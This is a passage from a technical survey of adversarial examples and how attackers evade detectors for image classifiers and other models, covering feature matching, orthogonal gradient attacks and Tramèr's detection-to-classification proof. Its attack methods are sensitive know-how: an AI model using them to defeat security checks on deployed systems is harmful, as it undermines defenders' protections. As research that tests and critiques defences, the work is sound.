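
Matching the representations of different images is older than the interest in deep networks. According to *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), Tatu and colleagues had already shown that small changes could give any two images nearly identical descriptions in SIFT, a hand-designed method of describing images that involves no training.

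Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, did the same to neural networks trained on ImageNet photographs. Their attack, now known as feature matching, takes a source image $x$ and a guide image $g$ and solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \|h(x') - h(g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty < \epsilon.$$

This method uses no class labels. Sabour and colleagues mostly used a budget of 10/255, at which they considered the distortion negligible, and could not make out the guide in any of the altered photographs. Yet when they matched the last hidden layer of a network called CaffeNet for 100 random pairs of images, the network assigned the guide's label to 95 of the altered images and the source's label to none. Other networks assigned the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

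They measured the quality of the match by the share of the original distance between source and guide that remained after the attack:

| Largest change to a pixel value | Distance left, second convolutional layer | Distance left, last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 79% | 32% |
| 10/255 | 66% | 12% |
| 25/255 | 45% | 5% |

At 10/255, the altered image was 88% of the way to the guide in the last hidden layer, but only a third of the way in an early layer. It was often the guide's nearest neighbour in the last hidden layer, closer than any real photograph of the same class. For 71% of pairs in CaffeNet, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours there.

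Sabour and colleagues tested whether the altered images looked out of place there, which matters more for detection. They fitted a statistical model to the representations of natural images close to the guide and calculated how probable the altered image was under that model. They also compared the directions in which its neighbours lay. On both tests it looked like an ordinary member of the group. Adversarial examples made in the usual way, by searching for a wrong label, fitted the same kind of model badly. They also kept more of the source's pattern of activity. In the last hidden layer, 39% of the units active for either the source or the adversarial example were active for both, compared with 12% after feature matching. A detector trained on the usual attacks can therefore learn traces that a matched image lacks.

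The linear calculation above is broadly right but understates what an attacker can do. Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image and repeated the search. This search never got closer to the guide than 80% of the original distance, whereas the full attack could reach 50% or less in all but the earliest layers. An attacker who recomputes the gradient as the image changes can find adversarial images that a single linear approximation misses.

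Feature matching also failed in some cases. With handwritten digits and low-resolution images, Sabour and colleagues often had to raise the budget until traces of the guide became visible. They also had trouble matching the last hidden layer of a network retrained to recognise photographic styles, although they matched the network's logits easily. The argument is therefore strongest for large photographs, where the attacker can change many pixels. CaffeNet, for example, reduces 154,587 input values to 4,096 in its last hidden layer.

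*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) extended the method to any target the attacker chooses, so she does not need a guide image and could, for example, aim for the average representation of all gibbons.

### A detector that adds noise

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proposed a detector that turned out to be a good test of the matching argument. The detector reads only the logits, both for the image itself and for many noisy copies of it.

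Roth and colleagues reasoned that an adversarial change fits one exact image and loses some of its effect when noise shifts the pixels. On CIFAR-10, the distance from an altered image to its original was typically less than a tenth of the distance to any other image in the dataset. They therefore expected random noise to push the altered image's features back towards the original class. It did, but the original class rarely became the top prediction again, so adding noise was not enough to correct the classification.

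If $t$ is the label that the network gives and $i$ is any other class, the detector computes how much the label's lead shrinks on average under random noise $\eta$:

$$\big(Z(x)_t - Z(x)_i\big) - \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[Z(x+\eta)_t - Z(x+\eta)_i\big].$$

It rejects the image if this drop, adjusted for what is normal for that pair of classes, exceeds a threshold for any $i$. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 99.1% of PGD images at a budget of 8/255 while rejecting 0.2% of natural ones. On ImageNet, at 2/255, it caught at least 99.6% across five networks.

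Roth and colleagues also attacked their own detector by running PGD on a loss averaged over 100 noisy copies of the image, the method that had beaten the dropout detector in 2017. Their detector still caught 71.4% of the resulting images at a false positive rate of 4.5%. They also tried following the gradient of the statistical test, which worked less well. This was a careful evaluation by the standards of the time, and they concluded that even an attacker who knew about the defence could not evade it.

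Tramèr and colleagues retested the detector on CIFAR-10 and first examined why the standard attacks failed. The drop is the lead on the image itself minus the average lead under noise. The invented figures below show how different attacks affect these two leads when the network labels an image "gibbon" and the detector rejects any drop above 1.

| Image | Lead over "panda" | Average lead under noise | Drop |
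|---|---|---|---|
| Real gibbon | 5 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Panda altered by PGD | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Panda altered by PGD averaged over noise | 12 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| Panda altered by Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2 |
| Panda with logits matched to the gibbon | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| The same, averaged over noise | 4.9 | 4.5 | 0.4 |

As usual, the model classifies PGD's images too confidently, and the wrong label on Carlini–Wagner images is not stable enough. Averaging PGD over noise makes the wrong label more stable, but its lead over the other labels is still far too large. The attacker needs an image that matches natural images in both confidence and stability.

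A natural image from another class has both, so Tramèr and colleagues copied one. They picked a natural image $g$ and used PGD to minimise

$$\|Z(x') - Z(g)\|_2^2.$$

This is feature matching applied to the logits. It fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the resulting images. A version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise needed thousands of passes through the network for each image and caught only 10%, because ten tests produce more false alarms than one, so the defender has to make each test less sensitive.

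The detector still caught some images because it reads the logits of the noisy copies as well as $Z(x')$, and the attack had not tried to match those logits. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the same matching loss over random noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejects natural images. Roth and colleagues had also averaged over noise, but with a loss that rewards excessive confidence. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) independently presented a very similar attack.

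Researchers keep proposing detectors of this kind. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes one for medical scans and argues that evading it is as hard as making an attack that survives noise, but such an attack was not very hard to make against Roth and colleagues' detector.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

A kernel density score measures how many natural images lie near the image being tested. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, pointed out that two images can have equally many neighbours at the same average distance and still lie in very different surroundings. They proposed measuring how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance.

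On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours, and in a solid block eight times as many. The growth rate thus gives the number of dimensions, 2 for the sheet and 3 for the block. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) applies the same idea around a single image. If $r_i(x)$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest of $k$ neighbours, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\big(r_k(x)/r_i(x)\big)}.$$

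With three neighbours at distances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, this comes to about 1.4. At distances of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, it comes to about 9, because the growing radius takes in all three neighbours almost at once.

Like Feinman and colleagues, Ma and colleagues assumed that an adversarial change pushes an image off the surface where natural images lie. The altered image's neighbours would then come from several surfaces, which should raise its LID. They found that its LID was higher, and that the difference grew in deeper layers. Their detector computes the LID at every layer and passes the results to a simple classifier trained on natural, noisy and adversarial images. A sample of 100 images provides enough neighbours.

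They presented the detector as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a finished defence, and left the effect of an attack's confidence to later work. They did test an attack that tried to lower the LID while changing the label, and it never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues attributed this failure to how the attack searched. The gradient points towards lower scores for the current set of neighbours, but the neighbours change as the image changes, so the direction keeps going out of date.

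High-confidence adversarial examples, made without regard for the LID detector and with a budget of only 0.015, passed as natural 97% of the time, compared with 98% for unaltered test images. Pushing an image further into the wrong class probably also brings it among that class's usual neighbours, though Athalye and colleagues did not test this. They asked whether a high LID is a basic property of adversarial examples or only a by-product of certain attacks. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found the score ineffective on adversarial examples made on a different network, which is a reason to suspect it is a by-product.

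### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an image's representation lies from the average of the nearest class. They first compute the average representation $\mu_c$ for each class $c$, and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how representations spread out around their class averages. The suspicion score of a new image is then

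$$\min_c \; (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (h(x) - \mu_c).$$

This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations that are unusual for the class. Suppose one feature typically varies by 1 within a class and another, unrelated feature by 10. A deviation of 5 from the class average adds 25 to the squared distance if it is on the first feature, but only 0.25 if it is on the second.

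Lee and colleagues computed the score at many layers and combined the results with weights learned from examples. They also nudged each image in the direction that lowers its distance before scoring it, which helped separate natural images from abnormal ones. With a Carlini–Wagner attack on a CIFAR-10 network, their detector gave a random adversarial image a more suspicious score than a random natural one 95.8% of the time, compared with 82.2% for LID. After training only on fast gradient sign images, it still did so 93.9% of the time.

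Lee and colleagues used an unusual test against an attacker who knew how the detector worked. They generated images with a small Mahalanobis distance from a target class. The results looked like random noise. The classifier gave them the target label, but the detector still told them apart from CIFAR-10 photographs better than its rivals did. Lee and colleagues took this as evidence of robustness, but their test did not cover an attacker who starts from a real photograph and changes it slightly. That attacker is in a better position, because much of what the early layers compute will still be typical of a natural image.

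*Learning To Characterize Adversarial Subspaces* (2019) used a version of feature matching that moves an adversarial example towards the representation of the nearest natural image with a different label. This fooled LID up to 72% of the time and a detector that the paper abbreviates as MDA, apparently the Mahalanobis one, up to 80% of the time. The paper's own detector, which uses the positions of neighbouring images, missed only 16%, but nobody independent had chosen the attack. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020) cites earlier work in which a white-box attack defeated the Mahalanobis detector. It attributes the failure to overlap, because no distance can separate adversarial from natural representations where they occupy the same region.

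More recently, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested a Mahalanobis detector, still a common baseline in papers on new detectors, on CIFAR-10. The detector caught every altered image when the attacker ignored it and none when the attacker took it into account. A second detector, fitted to data the attacker had not used, also caught none. This agrees with the claim that keeping a detector secret does not help when the representation itself has moved. However, the changes had an L2 size of about 12, far above the usual limits for CIFAR-10, so the result is weak evidence about whether smaller changes would also work.

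### Useful patterns that people don't notice

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers one explanation of why features move so easily. It argues that natural images contain faint patterns, called non-robust features, that help to predict the class but that a small change can reverse. A network trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps, whether or not a person would notice it. On this account, the attacker has added faint patterns to the panda image that really are typical of gibbons, so its representation in the later layers isn't strange.

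The main experiment altered training images so that a network gave them a wrong label, and recorded that label as correct. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled "cat". Yet a new network trained only on these images did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. The small alterations contained the only connection between image and label that could have helped it.

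Preetum Nakkiran replied the same year in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that this cannot be true of all adversarial examples. He built some that did not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them with the wrong labels learned nothing useful about ordinary images. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn to classify from another network's ordinary mistakes, so the second network in the original experiment may have picked up some of what the first had learned.

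An earlier result from Sabour and colleagues also limits how much non-robust features can explain. They applied feature matching to untrained copies of CaffeNet with random weights. With one kind of random weights, the attack at 10/255 left 12% of the distance in the last hidden layer, the same as in the trained network. With another kind, it left 26%. The structure of the network therefore seems to be enough, without non-robust features, to explain why small changes move a representation so far. Non-robust features may still explain why an altered image gets a particular wrong label in a trained network, and why the same change often fools other networks.

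### Whether hidden layers are worse than pixels

This evidence does not show that detectors that read internal representations are easier to fool than other detectors. Detectors that read pixels also failed in the 2017 tests. Among the schemes that could be compared directly on MNIST, the kernel density score, which reads the last hidden layer, was the hardest to attack. This may be partly because feature matching works poorly on digits.

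In principle, a detector that reads the pixels can learn anything that a detector reading $h(x)$ can, because the network computes $h(x)$ from the pixels. But $h(x)$ can lose information that the pixels contain. If an altered panda and a real gibbon have the same representation, every detector on that layer must give them the same output, even though their pixels differ. A detector that reads pixels directly has a gain of 1 in every direction, meaning its input changes exactly as much as the image does, so an attacker can match the gibbon exactly only by turning the panda into that photograph.

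In practice, this extra information has not helped much. A defender has to know which of the many possible pixel differences to look for, and a neural network trained to find them can itself be fooled by adversarial examples. Reading hidden layers instead of pixels does limit what a detector can find, but the detectors tested so far seem to have failed before that limit mattered.

### Possible repairs

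One possible fix is to read many layers at once. If two images match exactly at one layer, they match at all later ones, so the earliest layer in the set is the hardest obstacle. Sabour and colleagues' attack still left two thirds of the distance to the guide image in the second convolutional layer at 10/255. But the attacker only has to bring the combined score below the threshold, not match a particular guide image in every layer, and attacks have succeeded against the LID and Mahalanobis detectors, which both combined many layers. The best figures come from *When Not to Classify* (2017), which describes a detector that models the usual activity of several layers. In the paper's own test, at a false positive rate of 12%, a white-box attacker got past both classifier and detector in at most about 25% of attempts, compared with 19% for an attacker without that access. The paper reports only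 one white-box attack, so a better one might succeed more often.

A defender could also read the representation of a separate network. This helps against an attacker who doesn't have that network. On average, only 54% of the images that Sabour and colleagues matched on one network were misclassified by another, and the other network usually did not give them the guide's label. But an attacker who has both networks can match both at once. If $h_2$ is the representation in the separate network, she minimises

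$$\|h(x') - h(g)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|h_2(x') - h_2(g)\|_2^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The matching argument then applies to the two lists of values taken together. The match may cost more, but two ordinary networks with high gains give no reason to expect that it will cost much more.

The most promising fix is to change the representation itself. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* tries to remove the overlap between natural and adversarial representations through training. Adversarial training addresses the problem more directly, because it penalises the network when small changes to the image have large effects. In the linear example, cutting the gain from 10 to 2 would increase the change to the image needed to close a gap of 5 from 0.5 to 2.5. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Engstrom and colleagues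 (2019) showing that on adversarially trained networks it is hard to match the logits of an image from another class. They therefore expected their attack on Roth and colleagues' detector to do badly if the defender used such a network, and left open whether a better attack exists.

With a representation like that, the classifier is already robust on many images and needs no detector for them. A detector can help only on images where the attacker can change the label but cannot make the features look natural for the new class. Even the best adversarially trained models mislabel many images under attack, so a detector could still help. How much it would help depends on how far an attacker can move the features of those images, and therefore on the robustness of $h$.

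## Fooling a classifier and a detector at the same time

An image that fools both a classifier and its detector may exist but be hard to find. Feature matching gives the attacker a single goal, copying the representation of a natural image, but that goal is stricter than necessary. She only needs an image within the budget that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. Searching for one directly is harder than attacking a classifier alone, and Carlini and Wagner called finding a suitable loss function the most difficult step in attacking a detector. So a detector can look effective because the search failed, even if it rules out few adversarial examples.

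### Two conditions and one weight

A detector makes the attacker's search harder, as Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. An attacker who uses PGD against a classifier has to stay within the budget and reach a wrong label. PGD enforces the budget at every step, so she only has to search for a wrong label, which depends on the pixels in a complicated, non-linear way. Evading a detector is a second condition that depends on the pixels in this way, but an ordinary search lowers only one quantity.

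The usual solution is to add the two together and minimise

$$\ell(x') + \lambda\, s(x')$$

where $\ell$ is the classifier's loss for the target label, $s$ is the detector's score and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the detector counts.

Take an image with only two pixels. Suppose that the gradient of the classifier's loss is (1, 0) and the gradient of the detector's score is (−0.8, 0.6), so the two partly oppose each other. The gradient of the sum is (1 − 0.8λ, 0.6λ), and the attacker takes a small step against it. The table shows how fast each quantity falls:

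| Weight λ | Fall in classifier's loss | Fall in detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 (it rises) |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.6 (it rises) | 1.2 |

Both fall only if λ lies between 0.8 and 1.25. If the classifier's gradient were a tenth as long, the range would be 0.08 to 0.125. Gradient lengths can change by much more than a factor of ten during a search, so a weight that works near the original image may fail near the boundary between two classes, and there may be no single value that works throughout. An attack with a bad weight can still succeed if the gradients later point in more compatible directions, but the attacker cannot count on that.

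Bryniarski and colleagues call the typical result perturbation waste. The attacker has used up her budget pushing the detector's score far below the threshold, when just below would have been enough, and the network still labels the image "panda". Waste can also occur when the network labels the image "gibbon" with more confidence than the attack needs, but the detector still rejects it. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the kernel density score avoided some of this waste because each of its two losses stopped falling at a set point. But while neither condition was met, the attack still needed a weight to balance the two losses.

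### Stepping on one condition at a time

Bryniarski and colleagues' simpler remedy, selective gradient descent, removes the weight. At each step, the attacker follows the gradient of $\ell$, ignoring the detector, unless the network already gives the target label, in which case she follows the gradient of $s$. Because she uses only one gradient at a time, it no longer matters if one is much longer than the other.

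This can still go badly when the gradients point in nearly opposite directions, because each step on one condition undoes the last step on the other. Orthogonal gradient descent therefore removes the harmful part of each step. If $v$ is the gradient that the attacker wants to follow and $u$ is the other one, she uses

$$v - \frac{v \cdot u}{u \cdot u}\,u.$$

With $v = (1, 0)$ and $u = (-0.8, 0.6)$, the product $v \cdot u$ is −0.8 and $u \cdot u$ is 1. The result is

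$$(1, 0) + 0.8 \times (-0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, 0.48).$$

This is orthogonal to $u$, since $0.36 \times (-0.8) + 0.48 \times 0.6 = 0$. A small step against it lowers the classifier's loss and leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. Progress is slower, with the loss falling by 0.36 instead of 1, but the attacker doesn't have to win back lost ground. (The formula printed in the paper appears to project the wrong gradient. Read literally, it gives (1.8, 0), which would raise the detector's score. The surrounding text describes the orthogonal version.)

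The calculation holds only for small steps. It also fails if the attacker keeps only the sign of each entry, as PGD usually does, because the resulting step, (1, 1), is not orthogonal to $u$. Bryniarski and colleagues define their steps with the full gradient. If $v$ and $u$ point in exactly opposite directions, the subtraction leaves nothing, and no small step can improve one condition without making the other worse.

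### Four detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tried both methods on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong label and counted as a success only if the classifier gave that label and the detector accepted the image. They used L-infinity budgets of 0.01 and 0.031 (about 8/255), and set the thresholds so that each detector wrongly rejected 5% or 50% of natural images. A detector that rejects half of natural images is useless in practice, so the 50% setting is an extreme test of the attack. The figures are success rates, with orthogonal steps before the slash and selective steps after it.

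| Detector | Original tests | Budget 0.01, 5% false positives | Budget 0.01, 50% false positives | Budget 0.031, 5% false positives | Budget 0.031, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% / 99.8% | 93% / 50.5% | 100% / 99.6% | 92% / 62.8% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 37.4% / 83% | 16.3% / 44.1% | 100% / 100% | 71.8% / 86.5% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93.1% / 91.1% | 76.6% / 49.1% | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 88.6% |
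| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% / not run | 54% / not run | 100% / not run | 62% / not run |

For the honeypot detector of Shan and colleagues (2020), the defender plants small patterns during training that make the network give a particular label. An attacker who follows the gradient towards that label tends to rediscover a planted pattern, and the detector recognises the activations it causes. In the original tests, 2% of attacks succeeded. With orthogonal steps, 100% succeeded at the same budget and a false positive rate of 5%, and Shan and colleagues confirmed that the new images evaded their detector. Attackers could evidently still produce a wrong label without reproducing the planted patterns.

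Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the activations of the classifier's fully connected layers. It resisted attack best at the smaller perturbation budget. At that budget, selective steps succeeded more than twice as often as orthogonal ones, so neither method is always better. The Sensitivity Inconsistency detector runs each image through a second classifier that first applies a wavelet transform, and rejects the image if the two classifiers disagree too much.

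The steganalysis detector uses methods for finding messages hidden in pictures. It counts how often one difference between neighbouring pixels follows another, on the theory that an attack disturbs these patterns. Counting has no useful gradient, so Bryniarski and colleagues built a differentiable approximation. They also replaced the final classifier with a small neural network and left out the more complex of the two sets of features. Because of these changes, their evidence against the original detector is weaker than their evidence against the other three, for which they had the designers' own code.

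At the 50% setting, a natural image passes only half the time, so a success rate above 50% means the detector flagged altered images less often than natural ones. This happened with all four detectors at the larger budget.

These results compare the new attacks with those in the original papers, not with a carefully tuned weighted sum, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from avoiding waste. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their method blindly, because another defence may need a different adaptation.

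### When hiding an attack weakens it

Two preprints from 2026 report cases, both outside image classification, in which an attacker who hid from the detector lost most of the attack's effect. Chen, Ji and Guo (2026), in *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, studied robot-control models that predict a short stretch of the future from a camera image. A planner or safety check may rely on that prediction, so an attacker could do harm by altering the image to spoil the prediction. Chen and colleagues measured this damage, which they call corruption, as one minus the cosine similarity between the predictions for the altered and original images.

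Their detector uses the denoising network that the model already needs to generate predictions. It scores a prediction by how much this network changes it at low noise levels, and the change is small for natural-looking predictions. The attacker knew the detector and minimised −corruption + λ × score, to corrupt the prediction while keeping the score low. This was done with four fixed values of λ on four tasks. The AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random natural one, so guessing gives 0.5.

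| Weight λ | AUC | Detector's score (natural: 0.369) | Corruption | Share of full corruption kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.562 | 0.279 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.407 | 0.241 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.345 | 0.156 | 56% |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.337 | 0.064 | 23% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that no attacker can meet both goals, because corrupting a prediction means pushing it away from natural futures, which is what the detector measures. This argument overlooks predictions that look natural but show a different future, which would also count as corrupted. Such predictions seem hard to produce, though. When Chen and colleagues tried to steer the model towards a different scene, the attack closed only 21% of the distance, and the decoded pictures still showed the original scene.

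The table supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's. With a weight of 2, the attacker kept 56% of the corruption, and the detector usually scored her predictions as less suspicious than natural ones. She needed only to bring the score down to 0.369. Linear interpolation between the second and third rows gives a corruption of about 0.19 at that score, or two thirds of the full effect. The drop to 0.064 seems to have wasted perturbation, since the attacker gave up more than half of the remaining corruption to lower a score that was already below the natural average.

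A defender could also reject inputs with suspiciously low scores. Kumar and Mishra (2026) tested a detector that does this in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*. Graph foundation models classify items in many kinds of network, such as research papers linked by citations, and convert every network into one shared representation. The detector measures the Mahalanobis distance between an input's representation and the average for natural inputs, and flags inputs that are unusually far from that average or unusually close to it. The attacker added a penalty for unnatural representations to the attack's loss function. Attack success here is the share of the model's accuracy that the attack destroys.

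| GraphAny: weight | Attack success | AUC | GFT: weight | Attack success | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1.00 | 0 | 48% | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 12% | 0.54 | 0.05 | 58% | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 6% | 0.60 | 0.2 | 38% | 0.88 |
| 0.02 | 3% | 0.72 | 1 | 23% | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 1% | 0.75 | 5 | 18% | 0.88 |

On the model GraphAny, the attacker lost two thirds of her success when she brought detection close to chance. But the smallest penalty Kumar and Mishra tried already lowered the detector's AUC from 1.00 to 0.54, and they tested nothing between that and no penalty. Larger penalties made her easier to detect again, apparently because her inputs became too typical.

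On GFT, adding the penalty raised attack success from 48% to 58%. An attacker who can ignore the detector has more freedom and should do at least as well as one who can't, so the original attack must have fallen short because of either its search or its loss function. Kumar and Mishra also tried pushing representations towards those typical of a wrong class. This reached 66% on GFT, and the two-sided detector still had an AUC of 0.85. A defender needs to know how many attacks would pass at a false positive rate of 5%, which can't be worked out from an AUC of 0.85 or 0.87 alone. The test on GFT also made the attack easier by altering the representation directly, which an attacker who can only edit the network's links or text couldn't do.

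### Telling a real conflict from a weak search

Both preprints used a weighted sum with a few fixed weights, and neither used selective or orthogonal steps. Their results could mean that no allowed input achieves both goals, or that the search missed the inputs that do.

One way to check an attack's strength is to run it on a detector known to be weak. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) reports that a joint attack got only 16.5% of 1,700 previously detected adversarial images past the paper's new detector. The same attack got only 25.7% past the Mahalanobis detector, which stronger attacks have defeated, so the low figure for the new detector may be due more to a weak attack than to a strong detector. The paper acknowledges that its attacks could be improved.

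Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, offer a more direct check, which is to plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it:

1. The tester picks an image and draws random altered copies, some well inside the budget and some at its edge. She keeps only edge copies that the detector accepts.
2. She leaves the classifier's earlier layers alone and replaces its last layer with one that separates the inner copies from the edge copies perfectly.
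3. Every edge copy is now an adversarial example that the detector accepts. She runs the original attack on the modified system.

If the attack finds nothing, it is too weak to support any claim about the original defence. An attack could pass this test while ignoring the detector, because the detector may reject few images in the modified task. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, which uses edge copies that the detector rejects and requires the attack to find a mislabelled image that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector is unlikely to pass both tests. Passing both still doesn't prove that a failure on the real defence reflects a conflict, because the planted examples may be easier to find than natural ones.

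If fooling the classifier really conflicts with evading the detector, then finer weights, more steps, new starting points and orthogonal steps should all lead to about the same trade-off between damage and detection. Starting from an image produced by feature matching would be an especially useful test, because the detector already classifies it as natural. Opposite gradients at the point where a search stops would be evidence of a conflict only near that point, since a better solution could lie elsewhere within the budget.

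A proof would settle the matter. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) gives the condition for a network with an extra "reject" class. If $Z_y$, $Z_k$ and $Z_a$ are the scores of the true class, a wrong class and "reject", the defender has to show that

$$\min_{x'} \max\big(Z_y(x') - Z_k(x'),\; Z_a(x') - Z_k(x')\big) \ge 0$$

for every wrong class $k$, where $x'$ ranges over all allowed inputs. The wrong class then never scores higher than both of the others. Neither 2026 preprint offers such a proof for its detector.

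### Training the detector against joint attacks

The defender can also train the detector on the images that fool it. Metzen and colleagues did this in 2017, hoping to shrink the set of inputs that fool both the classifier and the detector. In *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023), the detection rate fell to 50.67% when the attacker alternated between the classifier's loss and the detector's. It rose to 95.74% after five rounds of training against such attacks.

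The strongest claims come from Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*. Their method, RADAR, leaves the classifier unchanged, so accuracy on natural images falls only when the detector rejects one by mistake. They first trained the detector, a separate image network, on ordinary PGD images. Then, for 20 passes through the training data, they attacked the classifier and the current detector together with orthogonal steps and updated the detector on the results.

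They tested six network designs on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers and 50 ImageNet classes, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and a false positive rate of 5%. Before this extra training, the detectors recognised ordinary PGD images perfectly, but joint attacks succeeded between 84% and 99% of the time on average, depending on the dataset and step type. After the training, they succeeded between 0% and 2% of the time on average. At 8/255, RADAR stopped 99.8% of orthogonal attacks on CIFAR-10. ContraNet, a 2022 detector without this training, stopped 89.8%, and the honeypot, Dense Layer Analysis and Sensitivity Inconsistency detectors stopped none.

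Several of Lapid and colleagues' results suggest that their attack was too weak. Its success rate generally fell as the budget grew, which Athalye and colleagues list as a warning sign. The rate reached 17% against some detectors in tests across different budgets, but didn't exceed 6% against any detector at 16/255. The detectors may have learned to recognise noise of the size used in training, as Gong and colleagues' detector seemed to in 2017. An attacker could exploit this by using less of her budget.

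On ImageNet, ordinary PGD, which ignores the detector, also lowered accuracy more than the joint attack in some cases. With one network, PGD cut accuracy from 70.2% to 61.1%, while the joint attack cut it only to 68.6%. After RADAR training, the attacker's loss levelled off at a high value within a few steps. Lapid and colleagues take this as a sign of resilience, but gradient masking can produce the same pattern.

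All these figures come from the detectors' own designers, and there seems to be no independent re-test of RADAR. A useful re-test would include attacks that RADAR was not trained on, such as feature matching, gradient-free searches and joint attacks designed to stay well inside the budget.

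## The proof that detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

Readers of a paper on a new detector often have only the designers' own figures, as with RADAR. Tramèr offers a way to judge such figures without building an attack. He proved that anyone with a robust detector can, given unlimited computing time, turn it into a classifier that is robust to changes half as large. A claim about a detector therefore implies a claim about a classifier, and researchers know much more about what robust classifiers can do.

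### Risk with and without a reject option

The risk of a classifier is the share of natural images that it gets wrong. Its robust risk also counts an image as lost if any allowed change leads to a wrong label. For a classifier $f_{\text{clf}}$, a distance $d$ and a budget $\epsilon$, Tramèr defines it as

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f_{\text{clf}}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,x') \le \epsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f_{\text{clf}}(x') \ne y\}\Big].$$

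The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. The maximum is therefore 1 if any altered copy $x'$ gets a wrong label, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages this maximum over all images. Robust accuracy is one minus that average.

A detector $f_{\text{det}}$, which here means the classifier and its detector taken together, can also answer "reject". Its robust risk is

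$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f_{\text{det}}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,x') \le \epsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f_{\text{det}}(x) \ne y \;\text{ or }\; f_{\text{det}}(x') \notin \{y, \text{reject}\}\}\Big].$$

Rejecting a natural image counts as a mistake, but rejecting an altered one does not, even if the alteration is tiny. Suppose a detector labels 95 of 100 natural images correctly, and for 15 of those 95 an attacker can find an altered copy that it accepts and mislabels. Its robust risk is 20%, because those 15 images count as errors along with the 5 it failed to label correctly.

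### Building the classifier

Theorem 4 in Tramèr's paper starts from a detector with risk $\alpha$ on natural images and robust risk $\beta$ at budget $\epsilon$. From it he builds a classifier whose risk is at most $\alpha$ and whose robust risk at budget $\epsilon/2$ is at most $\beta$. Given an image $x'$, which may or may not be an altered one, the classifier works like this:

1. It runs the detector on $x'$. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier returns the detector's label.
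2. If the detector rejects $x'$, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, it picks a label at random.

To see why this works, take a natural image $x$ on which the detector is robust at $\epsilon$, and let the attacker move it to some $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$. If the detector accepts $x'$, the label must be correct, because $x'$ is well inside the detector's budget. If it rejects $x'$, the classifier starts its search. Any image $z$ that it considers lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$, so by the triangle inequality

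$$d(x, z) \le d(x, x') + d(x', z) \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

Every image in the search area is therefore within $\epsilon$ of $x$, the range the detector is built to handle, so if the detector accepts it, the label is correct. The search always finds an accepted image, because the original $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$ and the detector accepts it. The classifier is thus right about every altered copy of $x$ within $\epsilon/2$, and it can fail only on images where the detector already fails at $\epsilon$.

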